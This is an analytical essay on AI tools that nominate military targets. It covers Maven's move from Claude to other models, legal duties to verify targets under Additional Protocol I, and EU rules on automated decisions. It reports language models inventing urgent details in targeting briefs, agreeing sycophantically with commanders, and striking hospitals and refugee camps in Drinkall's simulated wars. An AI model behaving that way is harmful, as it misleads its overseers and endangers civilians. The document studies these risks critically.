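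A fivefold increase would matter even if it were only an increase in capacity, because it could leave less time to check each target. Suppose each target takes an hour of staff time, with 45 minutes for searching and writing and 15 for checking. For the same staff to handle five times as many targets, each can take only 12 minutes. Even if the model did all the searching and writing instantly, the check would have to shrink from 15 minutes to 12. It would not have to shrink if the army added reviewers, or if checking took less than a fifth of the time to begin with.

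According to an article in War on the Rocks, a thousand strikes in 24 hours leave roughly 86 seconds for each targeting decision. That figure is the number of seconds in a day divided by 1,000, so it assumes that one person or team makes every decision in turn. With 50 teams working around the clock, each decision could take 72 minutes. The number of reviewers is not public, so the daily totals can't show how hurried the checks were.

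### The replacement of Claude

In September 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said that all work on Maven had moved off Claude "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The move followed a dispute over Anthropic's limits on the model's use. But several people told the BBC that Claude was embedded in Maven and that the department was still using Claude in the week before the BBC's 5 October report, including in operations against Iran. The Pentagon then stated that it "has ceased" using Anthropic's products, and gave MeriTalk the same statement (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). Michael's claim was probably premature, or true of only part of the system.

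OpenAI and xAI are the most likely suppliers of the replacement. Michael said that Maven users who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT liked them "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. He did not say which model handles which task. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported new models on GenAI.mil in August, but that is a separate platform, so its list of models doesn't show which ones Maven uses for which tasks.

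### An argument instead of a score

Suppose a language model sends the reviewer a short brief on the lorry. The brief describes a covered vehicle the length of a rocket launcher that parked beside a barn after rocket fire from the area. It cites radio traffic typical of launcher crews as evidence that the vehicle is a launcher, and includes an assessment that it will probably move before dawn.

In one respect the brief is better than 0.86, because it contains claims she can test. However, the phrase "after rocket fire from the area" omits that two nights had passed and that the area covered a square kilometre. The evidence also contains nothing about the lorry's next move. The model invented that detail, an error known as hallucination, and it gives her a reason to hurry.

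Such errors are hard to notice because the brief has the same assured tone throughout. A language model produces wording that is likely to follow from the request and the material, and a plausible invented detail can fit as well as a recorded one. Staff can check numerical scores against known cases to see whether recommendations scored 0.86 are correct about 86% of the time. They could do the same with a phrase such as "high confidence", but only if the model used it consistently.

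The model's answer also depends on how the question is worded. If asked "Why is this vehicle probably a launcher?", the model may give only reasons to think it is one, and omit alternatives, such as a lorry full of pipes, that it might mention if asked "What could this vehicle be?" If a commander has already told the model what he thinks, it may simply agree with him, a tendency that researchers call sycophancy. GZERO Media reports that the American military knows about sycophancy and hallucination in these models but doesn't yet have sufficient fixes.

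A language model can also give different answers to the same question, because software usually selects its words partly at random. If a model would recommend attacking the lorry in 40% of runs, an officer who wants that recommendation and asks up to three times has a 78% chance of getting it (1 − 0.6³). The reviewer would see only the answer the officer kept. If the software instead ran the question ten times and showed the reviewer that four answers favoured an attack, she could tell that the case was doubtful. Ten matching answers would be weaker evidence than they might seem, since one model reading the same file can make the same mistake ten times.

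A well-written argument may also convince people even when it is wrong. Human staff usually had to put effort into writing a clear and detailed brief, so reviewers could treat its quality as a sign that someone competent had examined the case. A language model can produce such a brief as easily for a weak nomination as for a strong one.

It is unclear how much such a brief would sway an officer under orders. She has legal duties and may have intelligence that contradicts it, but her superiors may want a quick decision. The Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* were warier of software than of human intelligence officers.

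### Target choices in simulated wars

Drinkall examined what language models choose to attack when nobody reviews their choices. He adapted a simulation by Rivera and colleagues in which the same model plays several fictional countries in a crisis. In his version, six countries fight an air conflict over 14 turns, each choosing up to three actions a turn from a list of 30. Half the actions are strikes, with five on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and ports, which serve both soldiers and civilians, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps.

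He ran 30 simulations with each of three models, ten set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East. To compare the harm, he gave each type of strike on a civilian or dual-use target a fixed number of expected civilian casualties, averaged from three real attacks. A strike on a bridge counts as 5 casualties and a strike on a hospital as 210.

| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
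|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian targets struck per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Simulations with at least one such strike | About 2 in 3 | About 1 in 3 | About 1 in 6 |
| Dual-use targets struck per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Expected casualties per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| The same, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

The models hit fewer civilian targets than the roughly 42 per simulation that random selection would have produced across 252 choices (six countries taking three actions on each of 14 turns). But the principle of distinction forbids attacking any civilian target, so avoiding most of them does not satisfy the law. All three models also moved towards more harmful kinds of target as the simulated war went on. Each model struck civilian targets in some simulations and not in others, though only the region in the opening scenario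 changed, so a single test run could easily have missed the problem.

Drinkall concludes that choosing a model means choosing a level of legal and moral risk. His data support this for some pairs of models more than others. After correction for multiple comparisons, LLaMA-3.1 struck civilian targets significantly more often than Gemini-2.5, but GPT-4o did not differ significantly from either, and the models did not differ significantly in dual-use strikes. The conclusion still matters for the replacement of Claude. Michael praised the new models because users liked them and one was fast, but neither quality shows how the new models choose targets, and neither do tests of Claude.

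The simulation differs greatly from a targeting cell, because the models played governments and chose strikes directly, with no officer to reject them. Drinkall acknowledges that a menu in which half the actions are strikes may have encouraged aggression, and that he had no human players for comparison. People might also have escalated by the tenth turn. He tested publicly available models that had not been adapted for military use and are older than the versions of ChatGPT and Grok that Maven users tried in 2026. His method is probably more useful than his percentages, because an armed force could run it on each new model before deployment. He also cites a study by Mavi and colleagues of whether models refuse plainly unlawful orders, but he considers refusals an insufficient test because many targeting decisions are legally less clear.

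### Questions, counter-arguments and logs

Language models could also improve review. More than 100,000 personnel use Maven (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), and few of them can be expert at searching databases. With a language model, a legal adviser could ask in plain words whether any record describes a site as a school. In the Minab case, an analyst had noted the changes to the site in a tool with no link to the target database. A model with access to both might have found the note. But if it searched only the database and found no mention of a school, the adviser would feel reassured for no good reason. The model's answer should therefore list the sources it searched.

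War on the Rocks proposes using AI as a "live red team" that keeps testing recommendations against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. For the lorry, a model could suggest that local firms use the same radios, and recommend a low drone pass to look for launch rails. It could also raise doubts about a lawful strike. In the article's example, an enemy commander is secretly discussing a ceasefire, and killing him would end the talks. A model could warn of this only if it had access to records of the talks, which few targeting staff would be allowed to see.

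Counter-arguments also take time to read. At three minutes each, a thousand would take 50 hours, and the article concedes that questioning the machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saves. A unit could request counter-arguments only for doubtful nominations, but then it needs a reliable way to identify them. If the same model writes the cases for and against an attack, both may rest on the same misreading of a report.

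Software can log each exchange between staff and the model. According to the article, a review of the mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021 reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. A log could preserve every question, the documents the model retrieved, the answers staff discarded and the version of the model. It could also store the model's stated reasons, but the model generates those too, and they may not match the process that produced the recommendation. Investigators would probably learn more from the staff's questions and the retrieved documents.

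## What must a commander do to verify a target that AI has nominated?

The law of armed conflict requires people to check a nomination, whether it arrives as a score or as a well-written paragraph. The main treaty rules are in Article 57 of the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, or Additional Protocol I. Article 57 doesn't mention software, and armies applied it to reports from scouts and informants long before these tools existed.

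### The duties in Article 57

The table lists each duty next to the matching rule of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. The rule numbers come from a study by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), and the ICRC's *Precautions in attack* matches them to the treaty.

| Duty | Paragraph of Article 57 | Customary rule |
|---|---|---|
| Take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations | 1 | 15 |
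| Do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful | 2(a)(i) | 16 |
| Choose means and methods that avoid or minimise civilian harm | 2(a)(ii) | 17 |
| Refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive | 2(a)(iii) | 18 |
| Cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful | 2(b) | 19 |
| Give effective warning, unless circumstances do not permit | 2(c) | 20 |
| Among targets offering a similar advantage, attack the one that endangers civilians least | 3 | 21 |

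Article 50 also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one. According to the ICRC, forces in a war with an armed group may target only fighters and civilians who are taking a direct part in hostilities.

Neither the United States nor Israel has joined the Protocol. In *Considering the Principle of Precautions*, Neuman (2021) says it is widely accepted that customary law requires certain precautions, though states disagree about their exact scope and wording. He is a former head of the Israeli military's international law department but gives his own views. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual also requires feasible precautions, and since July 2023 it has required commanders to presume that people are protected from attack unless the available information indicates otherwise. Both countries therefore accept the core of the duty, and most of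 the argument about AI is over what it requires in practice.

### What "feasible" means

Under the widely accepted definition, a precaution is feasible if it is "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, points out that this standard is unusual because it lets a state argue that a particular check would be too burdensome, an argument it can't make against the ban on deliberately attacking civilians. The burdens can include slower operations, extra staff, danger to the state's own troops and missed targets. On Wolf's reading, an army must make the check if the humanitarian benefit outweighs those burdens. The law sets no formula for that comparison, such as how many hours of delay are justified to save one life.

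Lawyers judge a commander by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information reasonably available before the attack, not by what emerges afterward. Neuman says a commander needs reasonable certainty, or reasonable grounds to believe, that the target is lawful, but does not need absolute certainty.

### One man in one house

In a hypothetical case, an army fighting an armed group uses software that gives a man a score of 0.93. He has been in contact with two known fighters, has used six phones in a year and often visits a district where the group stores weapons. Recent local tests show that the software is right about nine in ten people with such scores. At nine in the evening, his phone is in a two-storey house with about five other people. He usually stays until morning and then drives off alone. A colonel must decide whether to bomb the house.

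If AI nominates a man in a house as a fighter in an armed group, the commander needs to know that the group's fighters are lawful targets, that this man is one of them, and that he is the man in the house. Wolf argues that the duty to verify covers each of these stages, because careless work at one can undo careful work at another. In 1999, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after misidentifying it as a different building.

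The score estimates only how likely he is to be a fighter. It is based on what Wolf calls proxy features, which are evidence that someone is a fighter, as a uniform is evidence that its wearer is a soldier, but don't make him a lawful target. If the phone leads to the right person 95% of the time and the two kinds of error are unrelated, the chance that the man in the house is the fighter she wants falls from 90% to about 86%.

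A linguist could spend ten minutes comparing the voice on the phone with an old recording of the suspect. Neuman lists factors that help to decide whether a check like this is feasible:

- **Doubt, and whether the check would reduce it.** One name in ten is wrong, and a common cause is a phone that has changed hands, which the comparison could reveal.
- **Age of the information.** Neuman contrasts a bunker that took years to build, where old intelligence may still hold, with a fighter who was at a house several days ago. The phone's location is minutes old, but the contacts date from the spring.
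- **Time.** The man will probably be there all night.
- **Danger to civilians if the identification is wrong.** Five other people are in the house.
- **Competing demands.** The linguist may have other work, as a drone might be protecting troops.

Unless the linguist has much more urgent work, the colonel must ask for the comparison. If she relies on the score alone, she has not done everything feasible. The answer would be different if the man were about to leave and fire a rocket. Neuman thinks a commander may reasonably skip further checks if reliable intelligence has already identified the target and the checks would seriously endanger the mission.

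The commander may let software compare the voices. Blanchard and Bruun report broad agreement that people may use automation to support their legal judgements, but only within limits, because people must retain agency over the decision. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, takes the opposing view that the rules on precautions do not in themselves require human judgement. Even on that view, the commander would need grounds for trusting the comparison.

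The software suggests a bomb that would destroy the house. The colonel must also consider other means and methods, such as a smaller bomb or an attack on the road in the morning, even though her screen may not show them. Wolf observes that attacking people at home, as Israel reportedly did with Where's Daddy, appears to maximise harm to bystanders.

The commander doesn't have to choose an option that will probably fail. Neuman recalls an Israeli air strike that hit only one floor of a house to spare civilians, but the leaders it was meant to kill were meeting on another floor. He also says that armies may save scarce precision weapons for later in a war, but that doesn't explain why this man could not be attacked on the road.

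**Proportionality.** The software can estimate how many people are in the house, but it cannot measure whether five deaths would be excessive, because deaths and military advantage have no common unit. The colonel has to weigh those deaths against the concrete advantage of killing this particular man. The one-in-seven chance that he is the wrong person reduces the advantage she can expect. Dorsey (2025) argues in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* that over-reliance on computational models can displace this kind of judgement and make civilian harm seem normal. A green label reading "within limits" would do both if it meant only that five deaths fell below a limit set for all targets of his rank.

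**Cancelling or suspending.** If a boy leaves the house on a motorcycle with the phone, the attack must stop while someone finds out who has been using it. Neuman says the duty to take precautions continues until the attack, and sometimes during it, and applies to anyone with the authority and practical ability to act. He rejects the view, once stated in a Swiss reservation, that the duty binds only officers at battalion level and above. The pilot therefore has duties too. Tracking software helps only if someone receives its alert. If the man's score falls to 0.70 after his name has left the approval queue, the new score might not reach anyone.

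An article in JUSTICE, a legal magazine, defends Israel's use of AI by arguing that it is used only to gather intelligence, with corroboration and legal review afterwards. That defense is good if the later steps would reveal a borrowed phone. According to the officers' testimony about Gaza, the later checks on junior targets were too brief to reveal one.

### A known error rate and doubt about one person

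Suppose the voice comparison is impossible and the colonel must decide from the score alone. She knows that one in ten names with such a score is wrong, and she cannot tell whether this is one of them. On a strict reading of Article 50, that is doubt, so she must treat the man as a civilian. This reading is attractive because, if a compound held 90 fighters and ten civilians, she could hardly justify shooting one of them at random on the grounds that he was probably a fighter.

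However, every source of intelligence is sometimes wrong. If any known error rate created legal doubt, an army could avoid that doubt, and remain free to attack, by never measuring its errors. The score is also based on the man's own calls and journeys, so relying on it is not quite like picking someone at random from a crowd.

This refutes the strict reading, but it does not show that 90% is enough. The Protocol sets no percentage. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, object to a single threshold of required certainty because they think it neither reflects practice nor properly balances the interests at stake. On their approach, a score that might justify attacking a man alone on a road as he prepares to fire may not justify bombing a house full of people.

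The error rate also affects how much checking the law requires. Wolf treats measuring it as the first possible precaution, because nobody can tell how much further precautions would help without knowing the rate. A measure that halves the errors removes ten in every 100 nominations if 20 in 100 are wrong, but only one in every 200 if one in 100 is wrong. In the second case, a large military disadvantage might make the measure unfeasible. A commander who avoids measuring the rate has therefore skipped a precaution and is not in a better legal position.

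The average is no longer the right figure once she learns something relevant about the man. Suppose a town register lists him as a phone repairer. That gives his six phones and his contact with fighters an innocent explanation, and the local tests provide little evidence about people like him. The presumption of civilian status is now much stronger, even though his score is still 0.93.

### When the software creates the shortage of time

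Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) says that a party that deliberately shortens the time for verification cannot use this to excuse a failure to take the precautions the law requires. This is a nearly circular reply to a commander who pleads lack of time, because what the law requires depends on what is feasible, which depends partly on the time available. The commander can also argue that speed has military value, since an enemy under constant attack has less chance to disperse or fire. Wolf accepts that slower operations and fewer processed targets are drawbacks that states may take into account.

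But those drawbacks should count only once. Suppose the software nominates 300 people a day. Two linguists, each working 12 hours, can check 144 voices, which leaves 156 names for another day. Whoever plans the campaign may weigh that delay against the benefit of the checks. If, in every 100 nominations, the voice comparison catches eight of the ten wrong names and wrongly rejects five fighters, it takes about 17 hours of a linguist's time and spares eight men and about 40 people in the houses with them. On these numbers, the check seems clearly worthwhile.

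If the army nevertheless attacks all 300, the colonel cannot cite the queue as a circumstance beyond her control, because her side chose the pace. It could have let names wait, raised the threshold or found more linguists. The situation is different when a fighter is about to launch a rocket, because the enemy has set that deadline.

Responsibility for the shortage of time may lie above the person who approves the strike. Article 57 addresses those who "plan or decide upon" an attack. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, which Wolf quotes, held that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence about targets, and direct forces to use available technical means to identify them properly. Officers who allowed a reviewer only 20 seconds per name may not have done everything feasible, even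 if she did all she could in that time.

### Better data and the duty to use it

An example from Neuman suggests that better data does raise the duty to verify. In it, a commander has reliable intelligence that soldiers are currently training at a site. A commander who also has live surveillance of the site must check it before attacking, but one who has none and cannot practically obtain it need not. A well-equipped army could therefore break the law by making a mistake that would be lawful for a poorer one.

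The duty requires only what is practically possible, and Neuman allows for drones' other tasks. An army that buys better surveillance also gains a military advantage, so it is reasonable to expect civilians to share the benefit, even though this seems to punish armies for investing and could tempt them to conduct less surveillance.

Fused data raises a harder problem, because the army may hold information the colonel has never seen. She can't practically consult a town register in a paper archive at nine in the evening, but if she could search it from her desk in ten seconds, she would need a good excuse not to. *The Law of Targeting’s Mechanization and Objectivization* (2025) argues that AI will make the law's relatively indeterminate standards more mechanical and objective. One possible consequence is that investigators will judge commanders less by what they say they knew and more by what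 they could have found in their systems. Nobody can read everything a modern army stores, so this duty must have a limit, but it is reasonable to expect her to search for the man's name and address.

Taken further, this reasoning could mean that an army must use AI. Wolf treats the choice between human analysts and an AI-assisted method as itself a precaution. If the software makes more false nominations, that favours the slower human method, though its military disadvantages also have to be weighed. But he sees no reason why software must inherently make more of them. If it made fewer and the army already had it, the army would need a reason not to use it.

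Neuman's point about precision weapons partly answers the argument for a duty to use AI. The law doesn't always require the most accurate weapon, so it may not always require the most accurate software, but the comparison is weak because software doesn't run out as bombs do. A better reply is that software with a lower error rate than analysts can still produce more wrong names, because it nominates so many more people. A duty to use AI is much easier to defend for software that only checks targets, such as the automatic comparison with maps of schools that some experts want after the Minab strike.

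### Legal review before use

Article 36 of the Protocol requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A target-nomination tool isn't a weapon in the ordinary sense, so the duty applies only if the tool counts as a "means" or "method" of warfare.

The case against requiring a legal review of such software is that armies also choose targets with maps, spreadsheets and telephones, which nobody expects to be reviewed, and that the software does harm only indirectly. On the other side, Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that these tools increasingly take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, rather than merely assisting people. This may constrain or even exclude meaningful human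 involvement in legally significant decisions. Wolf describes the classification of people by proxy features, together with the human check that follows, as a method of warfare. He adds that using this method might amount to an indiscriminate attack, which the law forbids, if its error rate were extremely high and reviewers didn't correct the errors.

Wolf's description makes the better case for review, because it covers the whole procedure and doesn't require anyone to call a database a weapon. It would also exclude ordinary maps. The case for review is stronger still where software connects directly to weapons. Blanchard and Bruun mention experimental programmes that link decision-support tools to fire-control systems, so that the AI can automatically aim a weapon at a target for its user.

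A single review before adoption would still miss later changes in how an army uses the tool. Nadibaidze observes that the concern is how armies use these tools, which are not inherently unlawful. A reviewer could properly approve the colonel's software at a threshold of 0.95 with ten minutes for each name, and the army could later run it at 0.80 with 20 seconds. The approval would have to specify the threshold and the time per name, and another review would be needed if either changed or the model was retrained.

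The United States isn't bound by Article 36 but reviews new weapons under its own policy, so it also has to decide whether those reviews should include AI tools that recommend targets. Even a state that excludes these tools from review still has to do most of the same work, because its commanders must verify targets and can't tell how much checking a nomination needs unless someone has tested the software.

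### Criminal responsibility of the approver

Failing to take a feasible precaution violates the law of armed conflict, but it isn't automatically a war crime. The Protocol makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully". In 2003 the Yugoslavia tribunal convicted Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, and held that the word covers recklessness but not negligence. The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, and lawyers disagree about whether recklessness can ever be enough.

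If the colonel honestly believed the man was a fighter because the software had usually been right, she probably committed no crime, even if she should have asked for the voice comparison. It is harder to excuse someone who approves hundreds of names knowing that one in ten is wrong and that her check cannot find the errors, because she isn't mistaken about the risk. She could argue that each time she aimed at someone who was probably a fighter, and that soldiers always accept some risk of error. A court applying the Galić standard would have to decide whether continuing without a workable check was reckless.

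Superiors may also escape liability. Command responsibility makes commanders liable for crimes by subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. If a subordinate committed no crime because she was honestly mistaken, this doctrine does not apply. A prosecutor would then have to show that the officers who set the threshold and the pace were themselves reckless or intended the result. The state remains responsible for unlawful attacks by its forces even if no individual is guilty.

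A non-binding declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023 asks commanders to "exercise appropriate care". *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* takes this to mean making conscious decisions for the particular context, informed by how the system works, the user's training on it, the target and its surroundings, and the law. Training records could therefore matter in a trial. If an approver's instructors had told her that the software often tracks phones that other people have borrowed, she could not easily claim she was unaware of the risk.

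## What does civilian law on automated decisions count as human review?

Lenders, employers and public agencies also use software that scores people and leaves the final decision to a staff member. European courts and regulators have had to decide when that staff member's involvement is real. The disputes behind their rules closely resemble the one over target nominations, though the rules don't govern military targeting.

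### The token human

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This is in principle a ban, but it does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

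The word "solely" makes the ban easy to evade. If a bank's software rejects a loan application and a clerk clicks "confirm", a person has taken part, so on a literal reading Article 22 doesn't apply. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty of them restrict only "solely" automated decisions, which gives organisations a reason to add a superficial reviewer.

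European data protection regulators tried to close this gap in guidance, quoted by Green, by requiring oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The British regulator similarly said in 2020 that a decision doesn't escape Article 22 just because someone has rubber-stamped it.

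The reviewer of the covered lorry had the authority to refuse and, if she was properly trained, the competence. She would still fail the regulators' test because she never saw the radar trace and the radio intercept that raised the score. The Israeli officer B. would fail it more clearly, since by his own account he checked little except whether the target was a man.

In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 put the regulators' idea into legislation. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", and organisations assessing this must consider, among other things, how far they reached the decision through profiling. The Act doesn't define how much involvement is meaningful, though ministers can do so in regulations. The classification also matters less now, because the Act allows most solely automated decisions as long as the people affected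 can obtain human intervention and contest the result. The stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

### The SCHUFA case

The regulators' test is based on what the reviewer did, but the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has considered how far a score determines the decision before any reviewer is involved. Its judgment in *Case C‑634/21* (2023) concerns SCHUFA, a private German company that estimates how likely people are to repay loans, based on how others with similar characteristics have behaved.

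A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and told it to erase entries she considered wrong. The company gave her the score and a broad outline of its method but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

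The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, and OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court asked the CJEU whether producing a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on it.

The CJEU held that it is, because scoring of this kind meets all three conditions in the article:

1. **There must be a decision.** The court read the word broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
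2. **It must rest solely on automated processing.** Everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling.
3. **It must have legal or similarly significant effects.** The Wiesbaden court had found that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases if the score is too low.

The court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain how it had reached the score. OQ would have a right to an explanation only from the bank, which generally doesn't have that information.

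The ruling left open whether SCHUFA had broken the law. According to the court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the GDPR prohibits such scoring in principle when clients give it a "determining role". The Wiesbaden court still had to decide whether German law contained a valid exception. It had already expressed serious doubts, because the German statute regulated the use of scores but not their production.

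### A target score as a decision

If the officers' testimony is right, Lavender's ratings worked much like SCHUFA's scores. For junior men during part of the war, a rating above the threshold nearly settled whether the army treated them as targets. Under the CJEU's reasoning, producing that rating would itself be the decision, even if a person signed off on the target afterward.

This test is stricter than the rule the IDF describes, under which neither Gospel nor Lavender may be the sole basis for choosing a target. A unit could comply with that rule by also checking that the target is male, even if Lavender's rating still decided nearly every case. The banks probably also had information about applicants besides SCHUFA's scores.

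The CJEU inferred the score's influence from how often low scores led to refusals. The equivalent for targeting would be the share of nominations that reviewers approve, but careful and poor review can produce the same share. Suppose two units each approve 970 of 1,000 nominations. In one, the software made 30 mistakes and the reviewers rejected exactly those. In the other, it made 200 mistakes and the reviewers caught only 30, so the unit attacks 170 wrong targets. Some of the guidance that Green reviews has the same weakness, because it treats a decision as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. An investigator would also need to know the tool's error rate.

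The parallel with military targeting is limited. Article 22 protects people whose personal data an organisation processes, so it offers no model for a lorry nominated as a target, and only a partial one for a building. SCHUFA and the bank were also separate companies, whereas an army that both scores targets and strikes them is legally responsible for the whole process and can't shift that responsibility to a client. But a military reviewer who sees only a score lacks much the same information as the bank did, and can't explain the score any better.

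The most important difference is the legal effect of the classification. Once scoring counts as an automated decision, the GDPR prohibits it unless an exception applies, and the person affected gains further rights. The law of armed conflict has no general ban on automated decisions, so calling a target score a "decision" doesn't make it unlawful. The label could still help to show who is responsible. The CJEU's reasoning has no authority there, but it supports counting the officer who set the threshold among those who "plan or decide upon" an attack under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I.

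### An explanation that helps someone object

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) deals with what people may learn about how they were scored. A mobile phone company refused a woman, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information, including a score, that showed very good credit, and said it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The court in Vienna saw clear signs that this information did not accurately describe the assessment that led to the refusal.

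The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation wouldn't be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The main purpose of the explanation is to let people give their view of an automated decision and contest it.

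A reviewer of targets could use an explanation like that. For the covered lorry, it might read, "Without the radar and radio data, the score would have been 0.71, below the threshold of 0.80." From this she would learn which evidence the nomination depends on, and so what to question. The experiments on explanations give reason for caution, but she could at least check this explanation if someone showed her the data.

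CK knows her own finances better than any reviewer does, so when she objects, she can supply facts that were missing from the company's data. In Gaza, the man who had borrowed a phone was best placed to correct a mistake about it, but nobody could ask him.

Under the same ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the regulator or the court, which decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases is incompatible with the GDPR. Military secrets are more dangerous to disclose, but the same approach could work, with a security-cleared inspector examining an intercept that the reviewer isn't allowed to read.

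### Article 14 of the AI Act

The GDPR rulings concern organisations that score people. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies earlier, to the design of the software. It requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use.

Several requirements in the European Commission's *Article 14* correspond to problems with targeting tools. Overseers must be able to remain aware of the risk of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation, and to halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar.

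The rule is strictest for remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in street-camera footage against a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. (Some armed forces have comparable two-person checks.) However, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. The second check may therefore be missing when a false match could lead to an arrest.

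*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional testing methods cannot easily check whether a system meets a requirement for effective oversight. An inspector can test a stop button by pressing it, but it is much harder to tell whether an operator is aware of her tendency to trust the machine. Even awareness may not be enough. Green cites studies in which automation bias persisted after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the system's output.

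Article 14 doesn't apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, it takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight, will not apply to most targeting tools, because Article 2 excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sold the same image-recognition program to an army and a police force, only the police version could fall under Article 14. The GDPR does not cover national security either.

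### Rules that make flawed tools acceptable

Green challenges the assumption behind all these rules that a person with the right powers can reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes. London police using live facial recognition, for example, judged the system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Of the 41 documents Green surveyed, 20 address solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven require "meaningful" involvement. Few cite evidence that these approaches work.

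He argues that oversight rules can do harm even if everyone follows them, because they make officials feel safe adopting flawed tools and shift blame from the people who chose the software to the staff who operate it. Detroit police, for example, arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The technology's suppliers blamed the operators, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although the chief himself estimated that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

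At that error rate, even very good reviewers would not be enough. Of every 100 matches, 96 would be wrong. Reviewers who accepted all 4 correct matches and caught 90% of the errors would still approve about 10 wrong ones, so roughly seven in ten approved matches would be wrong. In such a case, the remedy is to improve the tool or stop using it.

Green also criticises *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing, but not to let it determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences. Armed forces are in a similar position when they say that software makes targeting more precise but that people make all the decisions. Both statements can be true, but having people make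 the decisions is reassuring only if reviewers catch the software's mistakes.

Some of Green's evidence applies poorly to targeting. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants and detained them instead. A reviewer who can only remove names from a list can't make the equivalent mistake of adding someone the tool left off, though she may spare a real fighter. Green also acknowledges an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of their tool's errors, and he says it is an open empirical question how far oversight can improve. So his evidence shows that human review is unreliable, but not that it is worthless.

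He also doesn't want governments to leave decisions to algorithms. He would require an agency to justify a tool in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then obtain public approval before adopting it. An army couldn't publish all of this justification, but it could still collect the evidence before using the tool.

### What a person on a target list lacks

Civilian law doesn't rely only on the reviewer to correct a mistake, because the person affected can also take part. Someone whom software recommends as a target has almost no opportunity to do so.

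| | Person refused a loan in the EU | Person nominated as a target |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Learns of the refusal and can ask how the score arose | Usually learns nothing before the strike |
| Contestation | Can correct the data and add missing facts | Can't explain that the phone belongs to someone else |
| Appeal | Can go to a regulator and then to court | Survivors or relatives can complain afterwards |
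| Time | Can still get a loan after a long dispute | Has none once the strike is under way |

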